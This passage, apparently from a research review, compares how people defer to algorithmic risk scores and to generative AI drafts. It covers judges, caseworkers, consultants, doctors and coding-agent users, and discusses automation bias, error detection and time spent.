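| Do their changes improve the result? | Angelova and colleagues: no, for 90% of judges. Grimon and Mills: probably yes, for caseworkers | *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*: 29% of sampled overrides were appropriate | Chanda and colleagues: no, doctors would have done better by always following the AI. Dell’Acqua and colleagues: yes, most consultants avoided GPT-4's usual error |
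| What happens to effort? | Dell’Acqua: recruiters spent less time when the AI was more accurate | | Dell’Acqua and colleagues: consultants finished sooner. Awan: no sign that agents made code review less thorough |

Comparing how often people follow risk scores and AI drafts tells us little, because the rates vary as much from one score to another as they do between scores and drafts. Changes over time are more informative, and these seem to differ. Virginia's judges relied on scores less as the years passed, whereas customer-service agents followed more AI suggestions over time, and experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users did.

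A likely reason for this difference is that a draft saves the user work, while a risk score does not. A judge has to choose a sentence whether or not she agrees with the score, so ignoring it takes little effort, but someone who rejects a draft often has to write the text themselves. The contrast is tentative because it compares one state's courts with a few companies' users, and the AI tools may also have improved over the period.

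The patterns mostly resemble earlier deference to risk scores in how well people tell right advice from wrong. Allegheny's staff and Shaw and Nave's volunteers both followed wrong advice less often than right advice, but not by much. Wrong advice made even trained doctors less accurate, so expertise doesn't remove the problem.

The errors may have different causes, though. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle know the answer, such as diagnosis. In forecasting, they have more often studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A lawyer who misses an invented case probably didn't look it up, but a judge can study the whole file and still predict wrongly.

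Errors in an AI draft can be harder to suspect than errors in a risk score, though they should be easier to confirm. A draft's mistakes are surrounded by fluent prose, while a score of 4 contains no argument. A caseworker who doubts a score can consult only the evidence, but a consultant who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask it for more arguments, as some did at BCG.

With both risk scores and generative AI, whether people's changes improve the result seems to depend on what they know. Caseworkers had information from the phone call, and consultants could use interview remarks that GPT-4 tended to overlook. Most bail judges and the dermatology doctors had less to add. So for decisions with a single answer, the way people use generative AI does resemble earlier deference to risk scores.

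Deference to longer AI drafts can't be compared with deference to risk scores, because people can accept part of a draft and change the rest. Overriding a risk score is a single decision, and researchers can see what happened to the defendant afterwards. A doctor may correct one sentence of an AI-drafted reply and leave a dangerous one in place, as some did in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Studies of everyday work record how much people edit, but seldom whether the edits made the text more accurate.

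The effect on effort can't be judged either, because the consultants' times include writing, which GPT-4 could do for them, while recruiters could save time only by looking at each application more briefly. To compare scores with drafts fairly, researchers would have to measure time spent examining the evidence separately from time spent writing. Agencies that use scores could start by recording which of a family's files staff open before they decide, with and without a score.
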